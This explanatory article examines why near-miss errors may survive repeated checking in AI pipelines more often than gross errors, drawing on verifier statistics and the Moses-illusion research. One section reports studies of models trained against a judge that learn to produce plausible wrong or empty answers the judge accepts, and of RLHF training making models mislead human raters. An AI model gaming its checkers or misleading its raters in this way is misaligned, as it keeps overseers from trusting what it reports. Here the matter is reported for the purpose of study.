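# Do near-miss errors spread further than obvious falsehoods through AI pipelines?

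## What is a near-miss error, and where can it be caught?

A near-miss error is a false claim close enough to the true one in value, meaning or reasoning that it looks right to whoever checks it. If a drug's maximum daily dose is 30 mg, "45 mg" is a near miss, while "300 mg" is a gross error, a claim so far from the true one that common knowledge is enough to reject it. The difference has become important in artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots, now write a great deal of text that other programs take as input. For example, one model may draft an answer, another may grade it, and a database may then store it as fact. A pipeline is a sequence of steps like this, in which each step takes in the output of the one before.

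Language models are prone to mistakes that look like correct answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked three times for Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, all valid dates but all wrong. The paper explains that a model can learn from its training text to avoid misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but nothing in the form of a birthday separates the right one from the other 364. Its central theorem is that, under certain conditions, a newly trained model generates errors at least about twice as often as it would misjudge whether a given statement is valid. The errors left in its output are therefore mostly ones the model itself could not tell from facts.

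### One dose, from label to reuse

Suppose a drug comes in 15 mg tablets, and its official label, the source document, sets a maximum of 30 mg a day for adults. A doctor asks a hospital's AI system for the limit. A search program first retrieves passages that seem relevant. The first mistake can occur at this step, because the program may return an old label or a paragraph about patients for whom 45 mg is correct. The generator, the model that produces the claim, then writes "the maximum is 45 mg a day", either because it received the wrong passage or because it misread the right one.

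The answer then goes to a checker, meaning any person, model or program that accepts or rejects a claim. In many systems the first checker is a model judge, a language model that grades another model's output (papers also call it a verifier or an "LLM-as-a-judge"). A pharmacist may then review the answer. If both accept it, a different system may copy the figure into a patient leaflet or a summary for the next doctor.

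The errors a checker can catch depend on the information it is given. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a small pipeline, a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. The judge, GPT-5.4, saw the same retrieved text as the generator. On a scale from 0 to 2, its average score for groundedness (whether the answer follows from that text) was close to the human raters' average, 1.667 against 1.632. Its average score for correctness was higher than theirs, 1.442 against 1.240. An answer can follow from the retrieved passage and still be wrong if that was the wrong passage to use. A judge that sees only the paragraph containing "45 mg" therefore has no basis for marking that figure wrong.

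Reuse makes the problem worse because the error can end up in the source people check. A nurse who looks up the dose in the hospital's own summary will find 45 mg.

The example is invented but plausible. OpenEvidence is a medical search tool that, by its maker's count, almost two-thirds of American physicians use. Jessica Bergsbaken of the University of Wisconsin–Madison and colleagues found that the tool made mistakes in dosing a heart medication and answered a question on miscarriage management with research that did not apply (UW School of Pharmacy, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, 2026).

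### Distance, plausibility and harm

People who call an error "small" may mean that it is close to the truth, that it is easy to believe, or that it does little damage.

How close an error is to the truth depends on the measure. If the correct value is 30 mg, 45 mg is numerically much closer than 300 mg, but 300 is closer in keystrokes because it only adds a zero, while 45 changes both digits. Sorting errors into "subtle" and "obvious" requires choosing a measure, and the choice can affect a study's result.

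Plausibility is how well a claim fits what a particular checker already believes, so the same claim can be plausible to one checker and not to another. To a pharmacist, 300 mg means twenty tablets a day and is absurd. A layman who has never seen the box and has taken 300 mg of some other medicine may notice nothing. The 45 mg figure, three tablets instead of two, could get past both of them. A plausible claim also doesn't have to be close to the truth. One of the birthdays that Kalai's model produced was 3 July, months from the true date in autumn, and a stranger would believe it just as readily.

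Expertise usually makes errors easier to see, but not always. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested models on false definitions of technical terms, some of which left out part of the meaning. In 78 cases, both reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, accepted a false definition that at least one simpler model had rejected. In some of these cases, the model filled in the missing part from its background knowledge without detecting the omission.

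An error's harm is the damage done if somebody believes the claim and acts on it. The size of a dosing error does not determine the harm on its own. *Don't stop the heart* notes that even small errors in potassium dosing can cause lethal heart rhythms. Doubling a dose is a larger error than raising it from 30 to 45 mg, yet it often causes no harm. The University of Maryland School of Medicine summarises a ten-year review of people who had taken a double dose of a single medicine. Adverse effects were rare, but beta blockers and calcium channel blockers, two classes of heart drug, could cause cardiovascular collapse.

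Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, show in one experiment that all three do not always go together. They planted single errors in model-written medical answers, then had a grading model score the original and altered versions against the same rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. One type of error changed a numeric threshold, for instance a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85. Clinicians agreed that errors in thresholds and doses could change a diagnosis or treatment, and these were among the errors that the rubrics detected worst. That fits the idea that near misses escape detection, but in another of their examples a dose a hundred times too high also left the score practically unchanged. The size of a dose error does not affect the score if no criterion mentions the dose.

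### Forms of near miss

The simplest near-miss error is a shifted number. A swapped name is almost as simple, as when an answer gives the correct figure of 30 mg but attaches it to a drug with a similar name. In *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (2025), a study of errors in medical notes, the best models rarely missed a single swapped item in a short, self-contained statement, but they had more trouble when finding the mistake meant connecting several sentences.

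An overstated conclusion widens a claim while keeping its names and numbers intact or dropping them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models, all now old, with the original texts. One trial had found that weekly dulaglutide, at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain treatments. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, omitting the dose, the 26 weeks and the comparison with placebo. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o, overgeneralised in 26 to 73 percent of cases, while summaries by Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals.

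Some of these shifts are so slight that they may not be errors. In a summary of a study on weight-loss surgery, "was associated" with fewer cancers became "is associated". Peters and Chin-Yee counted this as a broader claim because it reaches beyond the patients studied, but they did not assess whether it was true. Checkers also judge such statements differently. *Generics* are sweeping statements without a quantity, such as "the drug improves sleep". *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that language models rated them, and scientific conclusions generally, higher than laypeople or experts did.

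The last common form is one bad step in an otherwise sound argument. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) asked free chatbots in mid-2025 for antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. In one answer, for a 10 kg toddler, Claude correctly worked out how fast the dialysis machine would clear the drug. It then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day without showing how it got there, when the literature supported 800 to 1,200 mg. It also made a tenfold error in converting its own figure. The recommended dose was less than half of the right one, which is not especially near, but the equations around it made it look right. Hambrick and colleagues suspect that this appearance of rigour may be more dangerous than no answer.

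Sometimes the error in a chain of reasoning is an omission. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people and models on chains with a planted flaw, and both found a missing premise harder to spot than a contradiction or a fabrication.

### Plausibility checks and comparison checks

A claim passes a plausibility check if it fits what the reviewer already believes. For example, a reviewer might read "45 mg a day" and ask whether that sounds right for the drug. In a comparison check, the reviewer compares the claim with a source, a calculation or a test result. The same reviewer would open the drug's label, find 30 mg and reject 45.

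This distinction is central to the question because closeness to the truth should protect an error from the first kind of check much more than from the second. A checker who sees 30 on the label can tell that 45 is wrong as easily as 300.

Good checkers use a plausibility check to trigger a comparison with the facts, so a near miss gives them less reason to begin the comparison. *Lessons from Event Reports*, a patient-safety publication from Pennsylvania, describes a clinical pharmacist who noticed two drugs against stroke and heart attack on a patient's medication list, with no apparent reason for them. This plausibility check led her to check whether the patient was taking them. The patient was not, so she had them removed to keep anyone from prescribing them at discharge. If the wrong entry had been a drug that suited the patient's illness, she might never have looked further.

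Models may also fail to check a claim against its source even when they are able to. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) found that, when answering questions about open research problems, models overstate what related papers establish. The same models recognise most of these overstatements when asked separately to check them against the papers' full texts.

A checker can still miss a near-miss error with the source at hand. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, primary care doctors who had the relevant drug labels in front of them scored 67.4 percent on the easier set of questions about medicines. AMIE, a medical AI system that could search drug references, scored 73.8 percent. Answering a question differs from checking a claim, but both require finding the right line in a long document and reading it correctly.

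### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

Two numbers describe how well a checker works. The catch rate is the share of false claims that it rejects, which papers also call recall or the true negative rate. The false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that it wrongly rejects. Either rate is easy to perfect alone, because a checker that rejects every claim catches all the false ones, and a checker that approves every claim never raises a false alarm.

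In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models, all from 2025 or earlier, as judges of feedback on students' computer programs. Most accepted over 96 percent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 percent of the invalid. Only about 7.5 percent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge could miss most of it and still be right about most of the feedback overall. The table applies these rates to 1,000 pieces of feedback, 75 of them invalid.

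| Checker | Wrong items rejected (of 75) | Right items rejected (of 925) | Correct verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 92.5% |
| Judge with a 25% catch rate and 4% false alarms | 19 | 37 | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (53.5% and 16.2%) | 40 | 150 | 81.5% |

The checker that does nothing ranks first on overall accuracy, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest catch rate, ranks last. A hospital worried about overdoses would reverse that order if its pharmacists had time to handle the 150 false alarms.

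The two rates also distort any quality score that a judge hands out. Write *a* for the true share of correct answers, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. The judge will approve a share of

*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*).

The first term is the correct answers the judge approves, and the second is the errors it misses. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an example with *c* = 0.7 and *f* = 0.1. This judge approves 60 percent of answers when half are correct, but only 87 percent when 95 percent are correct. Its score is accurate only when 75 percent of the answers are correct.

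Models that check claims can err in opposite directions. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), models judged whether evidence supported scientific claims. Qwen3 wrongly accepted only 2 of the 152 claims that the evidence contradicted, while Mistral accepted 57. But Qwen3 also answered "not enough evidence" for 33.7 percent of the claims that the evidence did support. A checker may also catch more errors simply because it flags more items overall. When *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) showed models the page that a legal citation referred to, they caught somewhat more bad citations, partly because they became more likely to flag any citation, including valid ones.

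Published figures often leave out one of the rates. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), an automatic grader flagged 78 of 1,664 answers as wrong. A cancer specialist reviewed the 78 and found 48 with clinically significant errors, 15 with insignificant ones and 15 that were correct. Because the specialist reviewed only the flagged answers, these counts show how many alarms were false but not how many errors the grader missed.

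Catch rates depend on whether a system must identify an error correctly or only flag that something is wrong. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that flagged all 206 patients whose prescriptions had a significant problem, but identified the problems fully correctly in only 121 of them. A reviewer given a partly wrong account of the problem may correct the wrong line of a prescription and leave the 45 mg unchanged.

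### Two claims to test

The idea that near-miss errors spread further contains two claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

The first claim is that near misses pass a single check more often than gross errors do. To test it, the same checker has to be given both kinds of error, along with true claims, so that the catch rates can be compared. *SIN-Bench* (2026) offers an early hint. Models were nearly perfect at rejecting evidence that was irrelevant to a question, but when the evidence was relevant but insufficient, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.250 and GPT-5 scored 0.208. Each set had 24 items, so those scores represent six and five correct answers. A fair test also has to establish how far each error is from the truth before the check is run. If "near miss" just means "an error that looked right to the checker", the claim is true by definition.

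The second claim is that near misses travel further through a pipeline, so more of them reach the end and enter other systems. A small advantage at each check could add up over several checks. But this claim could be false even if the first is true. One careful comparison with the label would catch both 45 mg and 300 mg, and a pipeline that doesn't check doses would let both through. The second claim could also be true for a reason unrelated to checking, if models are more likely to repeat a slightly wrong figure than a wildly wrong one.

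## Why would repeated checking leave mostly near misses behind?

The effects of successive checks multiply. If each of two checks misses half of the errors that reach it, a quarter of the errors get past both. A modest difference in how often near misses and gross errors get past one check can therefore become very large by the end of a pipeline.

Let *m* be an error's distance from the truth, on whatever measure suits the case, and let *d*ₖ(*m*) be the probability that check number *k* catches an error at that distance. The check misses the error with probability 1 − *d*ₖ(*m*). Suppose the checks are independent, so that a miss at one does not make a miss at the next any likelier. The survival rate, meaning the share of errors still present after *n* checks, is then

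*S*(*m*) = (1 − *d*₁(*m*)) × (1 − *d*₂(*m*)) × … × (1 − *d*ₙ(*m*)).

The argument that near misses outlast gross errors needs one more assumption, that checks catch errors less often when *m* is small.

### A hundred errors and three checks

A hypothetical batch contains 50 gross errors and 50 near misses. Each of three independent checks catches 90 percent of the gross errors it sees and 50 percent of the near misses. The table shows averages over many such batches, so some counts are fractions.

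| | Gross errors left | Near misses left | Near misses as a share of errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before checking | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| After one check | 5 | 25 | 83% |
| After two | 0.5 | 12.5 | 96% |
| After three | 0.05 | 6.25 | 99% |

At the end, 125 near misses remain for every gross error. The checks still helped a lot, since they also removed seven in eight of the near misses.

The ratio of near misses to gross errors grows fivefold at each check because a near miss has a 50 percent chance of getting through, while a gross error has a 10 percent chance. Better checkers would not necessarily slow that growth. If they caught 99 percent of gross errors and 95 percent of near misses, far fewer errors would survive, but the ratio after three checks would still be 125 to 1.

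According to *Odds Law* (2026), each independent check multiplies the odds that an accepted answer is right by a fixed factor, which is the check's acceptance rate for right answers divided by its acceptance rate for wrong ones. A checker that accepts 95 percent of right answers and 10 percent of gross errors multiplies the odds of a right answer over a gross error by 9.5. If it accepts half of the near misses, it multiplies the odds of a right answer over a near miss by only 1.9, so it would take between three and four such checks to improve those odds as much as one check improves the odds against gross errors.

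### Why the average catch rate misleads

The figure of 6.25 survivors depends on every near miss having the same 50 percent chance of detection, but some real near misses are easier to detect than others. If a drug comes in 15 mg tablets, a pharmacist may catch a mistaken dose of 40 mg, because no number of tablets adds up to it, but miss one of 45 mg, which is three tablets.

Suppose half of the 50 near misses are easy to catch and half are hard, and each check catches 90 percent of the easy ones and 10 percent of the hard ones. The first check still removes 25, but 22.5 of the 25 that remain are hard. The second check therefore catches only 18 percent of what reaches it, and the third only 11 percent. That leaves 18.25 near misses, almost three times the 6.25 that would remain if every check caught half of what reached it.

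The average describes a fresh batch of errors, which only the first check receives. Han (2026) writes in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* that "Late gates face survivors, not fresh errors". Demographers have long known this effect. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's ruses*, describe how the individuals at highest risk tend to leave a population first, so the group's death rate can behave quite differently from any individual's. In one of their examples, the price of tomatoes at a vegetable market drops through the day because shoppers buy the best ones early, not because the tomatoes are spoiling.

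The chance that two checks both miss an error equals the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the miss rate, which measures how widely the rate differs from error to error. In the example, the miss rates are 0.1 and 0.9, so their average is 0.5 and their variance is 0.16. The chance that both checks miss is therefore 0.25 + 0.16 = 0.41, or 20.5 of the 50 near misses. Using the average alone would give 12.5.

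The formula comes from research on backup software for aircraft and nuclear plants, where engineers hoped that separately written programs would rarely fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved that such programs, even if their programmers never communicate, fail independently only if every input is equally hard. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, give a small made-up example in which one program fails on 0.58 percent of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on about 0.003 percent of inputs, but they actually do so on 0.37 percent, about 110 times as often.

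The second program still has some value. Littlewood and colleagues also describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than expected by chance, but groups of three that voted were still on average ten times as reliable as a single version.

Han works out what the same effect does to a series of AI checks. In one of his examples, half of the answers start out right, and each check accepts every right answer and catches an average of 70 percent of the wrong ones. Two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 4.7 percent of the accepted answers are wrong, 20 times the share expected if the checks were independent. After ten checks, 1.8 percent are wrong, about 3,000 times the share expected. If the checks never catch some errors, adding more checks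 eventually stops helping. If a tenth of the errors are of this kind, no more than about 91 percent of the accepted answers can ever be right.

Han tested this theory only on simulated data, but real judges do show the pattern. In *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, Iyengar (2026) analysed 11,015 wrong answers to a set of maths problems and found that at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one raised the acceptance of wrong answers slightly, from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, but on a set of hard science questions it cut acceptance by a quarter. A second model helps only if its mistakes differ from the first one's (*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, 2026), and often they do not. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors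 were independent.

Neither Han's theory nor Iyengar's data sorts errors by their distance from the truth. Repeated checking leaves the errors that those particular checkers have trouble catching, and these are near misses only to the extent that being close to the truth makes an error hard to catch.

### When a checker picks the answer

Many systems use a checker to choose among drafts, which also changes the mix of errors. The generator writes several answers, and the system submits one that the checker accepts.

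Imagine a generator whose answers are 60 percent correct, 20 percent near misses and 20 percent gross errors. A checker accepts 95 percent of the correct answers, 50 percent of the near misses and 10 percent of the gross errors. Out of 100 answers, it accepts 57 correct ones, 10 near misses and 2 gross errors. Wrong answers fall from 40 percent of all answers to about 17 percent of the accepted ones, but near misses rise from half of the errors to 83 percent.

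Writing more drafts does not get rid of them. Iyengar shows that if the system picks at random among accepted drafts, its chance of submitting a right answer to a given question is

(*a*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ),

where *N* is the number of drafts, *s* is the chance that the checker accepts a draft and *a* is the chance that a draft is both accepted and right. If the invented figures describe a single question, *a* is 0.57 and *s* is 0.69. One draft gives a 57 percent chance of success and two give 75 percent, but no number of drafts can give more than 0.57/0.69, or 83 percent. Extra drafts only make it more likely that the checker accepts something.

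On hard questions the ceiling is much lower. If the generator gets a question right only 5 percent of the time, and its wrong answers split evenly as before, 86 percent of the answers the checker accepts will be wrong. Consistent with this, *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) finds that the more attempts a model needs before an answer passes, the more likely the pass is to be false.

Zhou (2026) measured this effect in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using computer programs. When a small model wrote 16 programs for each problem and the system submitted one that its judge accepted, the judge's approval rate rose from about 47 percent to 88 percent. The share of submitted programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27 percent to 29 percent.

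### Training against a checker

Developers also use checkers to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a checker scores them, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones. A widely used method compares each answer's score with the average score of all the answers to that question.

Under the invented acceptance rates, what the model learns depends on how often it already answers a question correctly. If 60 percent of its answers are correct, the average acceptance rate is 69 percent. Correct answers are accepted more often than that, so training makes them more common. Near misses, accepted 50 percent of the time, become rarer, and gross errors become rarer still. If the model never answers correctly and its answers are split evenly between near misses and gross errors, the average is 30 percent. Near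 misses are then above the average and have no correct answers to compete with, so training makes them more common.

Experiments fit this account fairly well. Zhou trained a model on school maths problems using its own verdicts as the reward, with no answer key, and had it answer in a terse format that kept its accuracy low. During training, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 percent, while true accuracy stayed near 20 percent. The original judge, kept unchanged, accepted 65 percent of the model's wrong answers before training and 89 percent afterwards. The new errors it accepted were cleanly laid out but arithmetically wrong, so they were near misses in form even where the final number was well off.

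The gap was far smaller when Zhou let the model reason at length and it got most problems right. It also shrank when the judge had to write down its own answer and compare the model's with it, instead of, in effect, checking whether the model's answer was plausible. That judge accepted 1.2 percent of the wrong answers.

In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report a success for training of this kind. They trained a small model on maths using a judge whose stated confidence matched its accuracy fairly well. Without an answer key, the model's results were statistically indistinguishable from those of training on the key, and it showed no sign of having learned to exploit the judge. But when they trained only on problems the model mostly failed, the judge was less useful than the key, as one would expect if right answers were scarce.

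Training favours whatever the checker accepts, which need not be close to the truth. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the kind of mistake a checker makes matters more than how often it makes one. Random mistakes mostly slow learning down, but wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger may stall or ruin its progress. In one of the studies, 5 of 10 training runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers, which the judge accepted even though they were gross errors.

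It is less clear whether training on human approval has the same effect. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reported that this training made models better at persuading people to approve wrong answers about a story. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, then examined the code. The reward model, a program that stood in for human raters during training, was never given the story, so it could reward answers only for sounding plausible. The model being trained was usually given too little of the story to answer correctly. When they supplied the full text to both and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy above 70 percent. They reran only one of the experiments, without human raters, and accept that the incentive to mislead exists.

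### The price of suspicion

A stricter checker would catch more near misses, but it would also flag more true claims, and most claims in a decent pipeline are true.

Suppose that 1 percent of claims are false, and a checker flags 90 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it flags 9 of the 10 false ones and 99 of the 990 true ones, so only 9 of its 108 flags, or 8.3 percent, point to a real error. The UT Austin lecture *Intrusion Detection* uses the same figures for attacks on computer networks and warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable or ignore a system. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is therefore the limiting factor for such detectors.

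This problem gets worse along a pipeline, because earlier checks have already removed the easy errors. Suppose 1 percent of the remaining claims are near misses, and a checker catches half of them but also flags 10 percent of true claims. Fewer than 5 percent of its flags would be correct, so a reviewer would have to look into about 21 flagged claims to find one error. Three independent checks with the same false-alarm rate would flag 27 percent of true claims at least once.

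Extra checks can even make the accepted answers worse. In another of Han's examples, half of the answers are initially right, and each check accepts on average 67 percent of the right answers and 30 percent of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 79 percent after five checks, then falls to 62 percent by the twentieth. A few wrong answers are almost certain to pass every check, but hardly any right answers are, so those few wrong answers outlast the right ones in a long enough series.

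### Counting harm instead of errors

Even when near misses outnumber gross errors 125 to 1, gross errors can still matter if each one does much more damage. Suppose a surviving gross error does 100 times as much damage as a near miss. In the first example, the two groups would then do about equal damage, with 5 units from the 0.05 gross errors left and 6.25 units from the 6.25 near misses. After only two checks, the gross errors would still do four times as much damage as the near misses, 50 units against 12.5.

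The estimate for gross errors is also more fragile, because it depends on three misses in a row being very unlikely. If just one of the 50 gross errors is of a kind that no check looks for, it survives every check and does 100 units of damage on its own. This happened with the hundredfold overdose in the study by Farrow and colleagues. Larger errors also aren't always more harmful, as the case of potassium shows.

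### When the argument fails

The argument holds only if catch rates depend on how far an error is from the correct value. If every check compares the dose with the drug's label, the mix of errors stays the same. If one such check replaces the second reviewer in the first example and catches 99 percent of both kinds of error, the near misses left at the end drop from 6.25 to 0.125. They still outnumber the gross errors by 25 to 1, but only because of the other two checks.

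The argument also fails if nobody checks. A step that merely copies a claim catches no errors, so a pipeline with ten steps and one check filters errors only once.

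## What does the psychology of misinformation say about errors close to the truth?

Near misses outlast gross errors only if checkers catch them less often. Psychologists have tested this on people since 1981 with a question that contains a mistake. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even though many of them know that Noah took the animals aboard in the Bible. Language models are also prone to this error, which is called the Moses illusion.

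Erickson and Mattson (1981) first described the Moses illusion in *From Words to Meaning*. They warned participants that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. Participants still answered 52.3 percent of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong, despite having the relevant knowledge, according to Speckmann and Unkelbach's (2020) summary in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*. In a second study, Erickson and Mattson put the wrong name at the start of a statement ("Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark") and asked whether it was true or false. The error rate fell to 26.5 percent, but because they changed both the wording and the task, the result doesn't show which change reduced the errors.

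Their third study varied the name in the question. The closer its meaning was to "Noah", the more people missed the mistake. When the question said that Nixon took the animals, the illusion disappeared.

### Moses and Goliath

In *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025) varied the error's distance from the truth by writing two distorted versions of each of 20 trivia questions, one with a close impostor, such as Moses, and one with a weaker impostor, such as Goliath. Separately, they asked 25 people to rate each version's similarity to the original from 0 to 100. The close versions averaged 38.7 and the weaker ones 23.2.

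Another 200 people took the quiz, in which half of the questions were unaltered. In the distorted questions, one group saw only close impostors and the other saw only weaker ones. Participants could always choose the answer "This question can't be answered in this form". In one half of the quiz, they had five seconds for each question and had to hold a pattern of crosses in memory. In the other half, they had as long as they liked and were told to think as deeply as possible.

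| | Close impostors caught | Weaker impostors caught |
|---|---|---|
| Five seconds and a memory task | 13.5% | 28.9% |
| Unlimited time | 30.1% | 47.2% |

The two groups did about equally well on the unaltered questions, so the people who saw weaker impostors were not just more suspicious of everything. More time helped both groups, but even people with unlimited time failed to flag most of the close impostors.

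The effect of distance is much smaller here than in the invented example of three checks, where the ratio of near misses to gross errors grew fivefold at each check. People with unlimited time let through 69.9 percent of the close impostors and 52.8 percent of the weaker ones. At those rates, the ratio of close to weaker impostors would grow by about a third with each independent check and slightly more than double after three. But this difference appeared even though the weaker impostors were themselves near misses, only slightly further from the truth. Goliath, for example, is another man from the Old Testament, and Beucler and colleagues deliberately avoided unrelated names such as Kennedy.

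People also seemed to sense that something was wrong, even when they missed the error. Under time pressure, those who missed a close impostor were on average 74 percent confident in their answer, compared with 89 percent for correct answers to unaltered questions. Beucler and colleagues take this as a sign that the right name was active in memory at some level. Confidence dropped about as much for Moses as for Goliath, so in this comparison closeness made the error harder to catch but did not make people more confident in their answers.

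People can overlook an impostor, a wrong word put in place of the right one, even when the two are not close in meaning. In *The Moses, Mega-Moses, and Armstrong Illusions*, Shafto and MacKay (2000) asked questions such as what famous words Louis Armstrong spoke when he first stepped onto the moon. People usually accepted these questions, although they knew that Louis Armstrong was a jazz musician. He has little in common with the astronaut Neil Armstrong except a surname. A dose of 300 mg resembles one of 30 mg in a similarly superficial way.

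### Partial matching

In 1991, Reder and Kusbit tested four explanations for why people miss errors that contradict something they know. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how they ruled out three.

People seem to miss the wrong name, rather than noticing it and politely ignoring it because they assume the questioner meant Noah. Ignoring an error they had noticed should take an extra step. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to overlook small mistakes and answer the gist, and others to take each question literally and reply "can't say" if it was distorted. Answering the gist was faster and produced fewer errors.

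Skipping the wrong word doesn't seem to explain why readers miss these errors. Reder and Kusbit timed people word by word and found that, if anything, they spent longer on the distorted word when they missed the error than when they caught it. Trouble recalling the relevant facts doesn't explain the misses either, because studying those facts beforehand made participants quicker and better at answering ordinary questions but no better at detecting distorted ones.

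The remaining explanation was imperfect matching, which holds that a reader compares the question with memory and accepts it once enough of it fits. Animals, two of each kind, an ark and a biblical patriarch are enough. Moses fits well enough because he shares many features with Noah, whereas Nixon shares almost none. Reder and Cleeremans, who developed the idea in 1990, argued that people match only part of a sentence by default because it saves effort. They also found that the illusion gets stronger as more of the other words in the question fit the true story.

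Partial matching is useful most of the time. People rarely hear a fact in the exact words they learned it in, so anyone who demanded a perfect match would reject many true statements. But partial matching also gives a reason to expect that closeness itself makes an error more likely to be accepted, since each feature the false claim shares with the true one counts in its favour. For example, a reader may accept a wrong dose in a sentence that names the right drug, patients and illness.

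Kamas and colleagues then tried to help people detect distorted questions, and mostly failed. In one experiment, students first studied sentences such as "NOAH took two animals of each kind into the ark", with the name in capitals. On the quiz afterwards, they still answered 24 percent of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong with them. Without the capitals, students missed 29 percent, a difference too small to be reliable.

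In another experiment, some participants only had to say whether each question was distorted, without answering it. They missed 38 percent of the distortions. Participants who also had to answer the questions missed 37 percent, but the two figures are hard to compare directly because this second group could say "don't know". The participants who only looked for errors flagged more of the distorted questions, but they also wrongly flagged 11 percent of the sound ones, compared with 5 percent in the other group. After accounting for this, Kamas and colleagues found no reliable difference between the groups in their ability to tell sound questions from distorted ones.

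Printing the critical word in capitals ("How many animals of each kind did MOSES take...") helped people detect distortions, but they still missed 25 percent, compared with 34 percent without capitals. Part of the improvement again came from greater suspicion. Readers often accepted the wrong word even when looking straight at it, so Kamas and colleagues concluded that the mind matches features of a word's meaning rather than the word as a whole.

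### Money and expertise

Reder and Kusbit's test of politeness was weak because it relied on participants remembering and following their instructions. Speckmann and Unkelbach therefore showed the right response on the screen every time. In four experiments with 914 people, each question came with four options: the answer to the original question ("two"), a wrong answer ("three"), "can't say" and "don't know". Half of the 40 questions were distorted.

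In the first experiment, students chose the "two" type of answer for 49 percent of the distorted questions. They correctly chose "can't say" for 39 percent, but also chose it for 11 percent of the sound questions. The second experiment used an online sample and a clearer label ("This question can't be answered in this form"), and the error rate was 53 percent. Afterwards, participants had to name the right person or thing, for example in answer to "Which biblical figure took two animals of each kind on the Ark?" Leaving out every question on which somebody failed this test only lowered the error rate from 54 to 52 percent of the answers counted, so ignorance explains very little of the illusion.

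In the last two experiments, students gained 15 or 30 cents for each right answer and lost as much for each wrong one, while a third group had no money at stake. Across both experiments, students with 30 cents at stake fell for the illusion on an average of 7.8 of 20 distorted questions, compared with 8.9 for those with nothing at stake. The second of these experiments found no significant effect on its own. The money made students choose "don't know" more often but did not raise the number of correct answers, so they became more cautious without getting better at spotting the error. Speckmann and Unkelbach calculate that they paid participants an average of about €4 to prevent one wrong answer of this kind.

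Knowing the subject helps people catch errors more than money does. Cantor and Marsh (2017), in *Expertise effects in the Moses illusion*, gave graduate students in biology and history questions from both fields, such as "In what US state were the forty-niners searching for oil?" (They were searching for gold, in California.) The students fell for fewer errors in their own field and were less likely to repeat them later. But they still missed some, even when the wrong word was in bold and underlined. So a pharmacist is more likely than a layman to notice the error in "45 mg", but can still miss it.

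All of these people were making plausibility checks. They had only their memories to go on, and nobody had a Bible to open.

### What people remember afterwards

Missing an error can also change what a person later believes. Bottoms, Eslick and Marsh (2010) found in *Memory and the Moses illusion* that people who overlooked an error did worse on the same fact afterwards, although they had known it before. A single reader can therefore resemble a small pipeline, in which a claim that passes a check is later treated as knowledge. People also caught a larger share of the errors when errors were more common, so reviewers may miss more of them in work that is mostly right.

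False statements in stories have a similar effect. A psychologist writing in The Conversation describes a study that gave people a trivia test two weeks before they read stories containing falsehoods. Participants picked up the falsehoods equally often whether or not they had given the right answer on the test.

Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist known for her work on eyewitness memory, compared close errors with distant ones in *Reactions to Blatantly Contradictory Information* (1979). Participants saw slides of a wallet being stolen and then read an account of the theft that contained mistakes. When the account gave the wrong colour for the wallet, which they had all seen clearly, almost all of them rejected that detail. These readers also became more resistant to subtler mistakes elsewhere in the same account, as if the obvious error had put them on guard.

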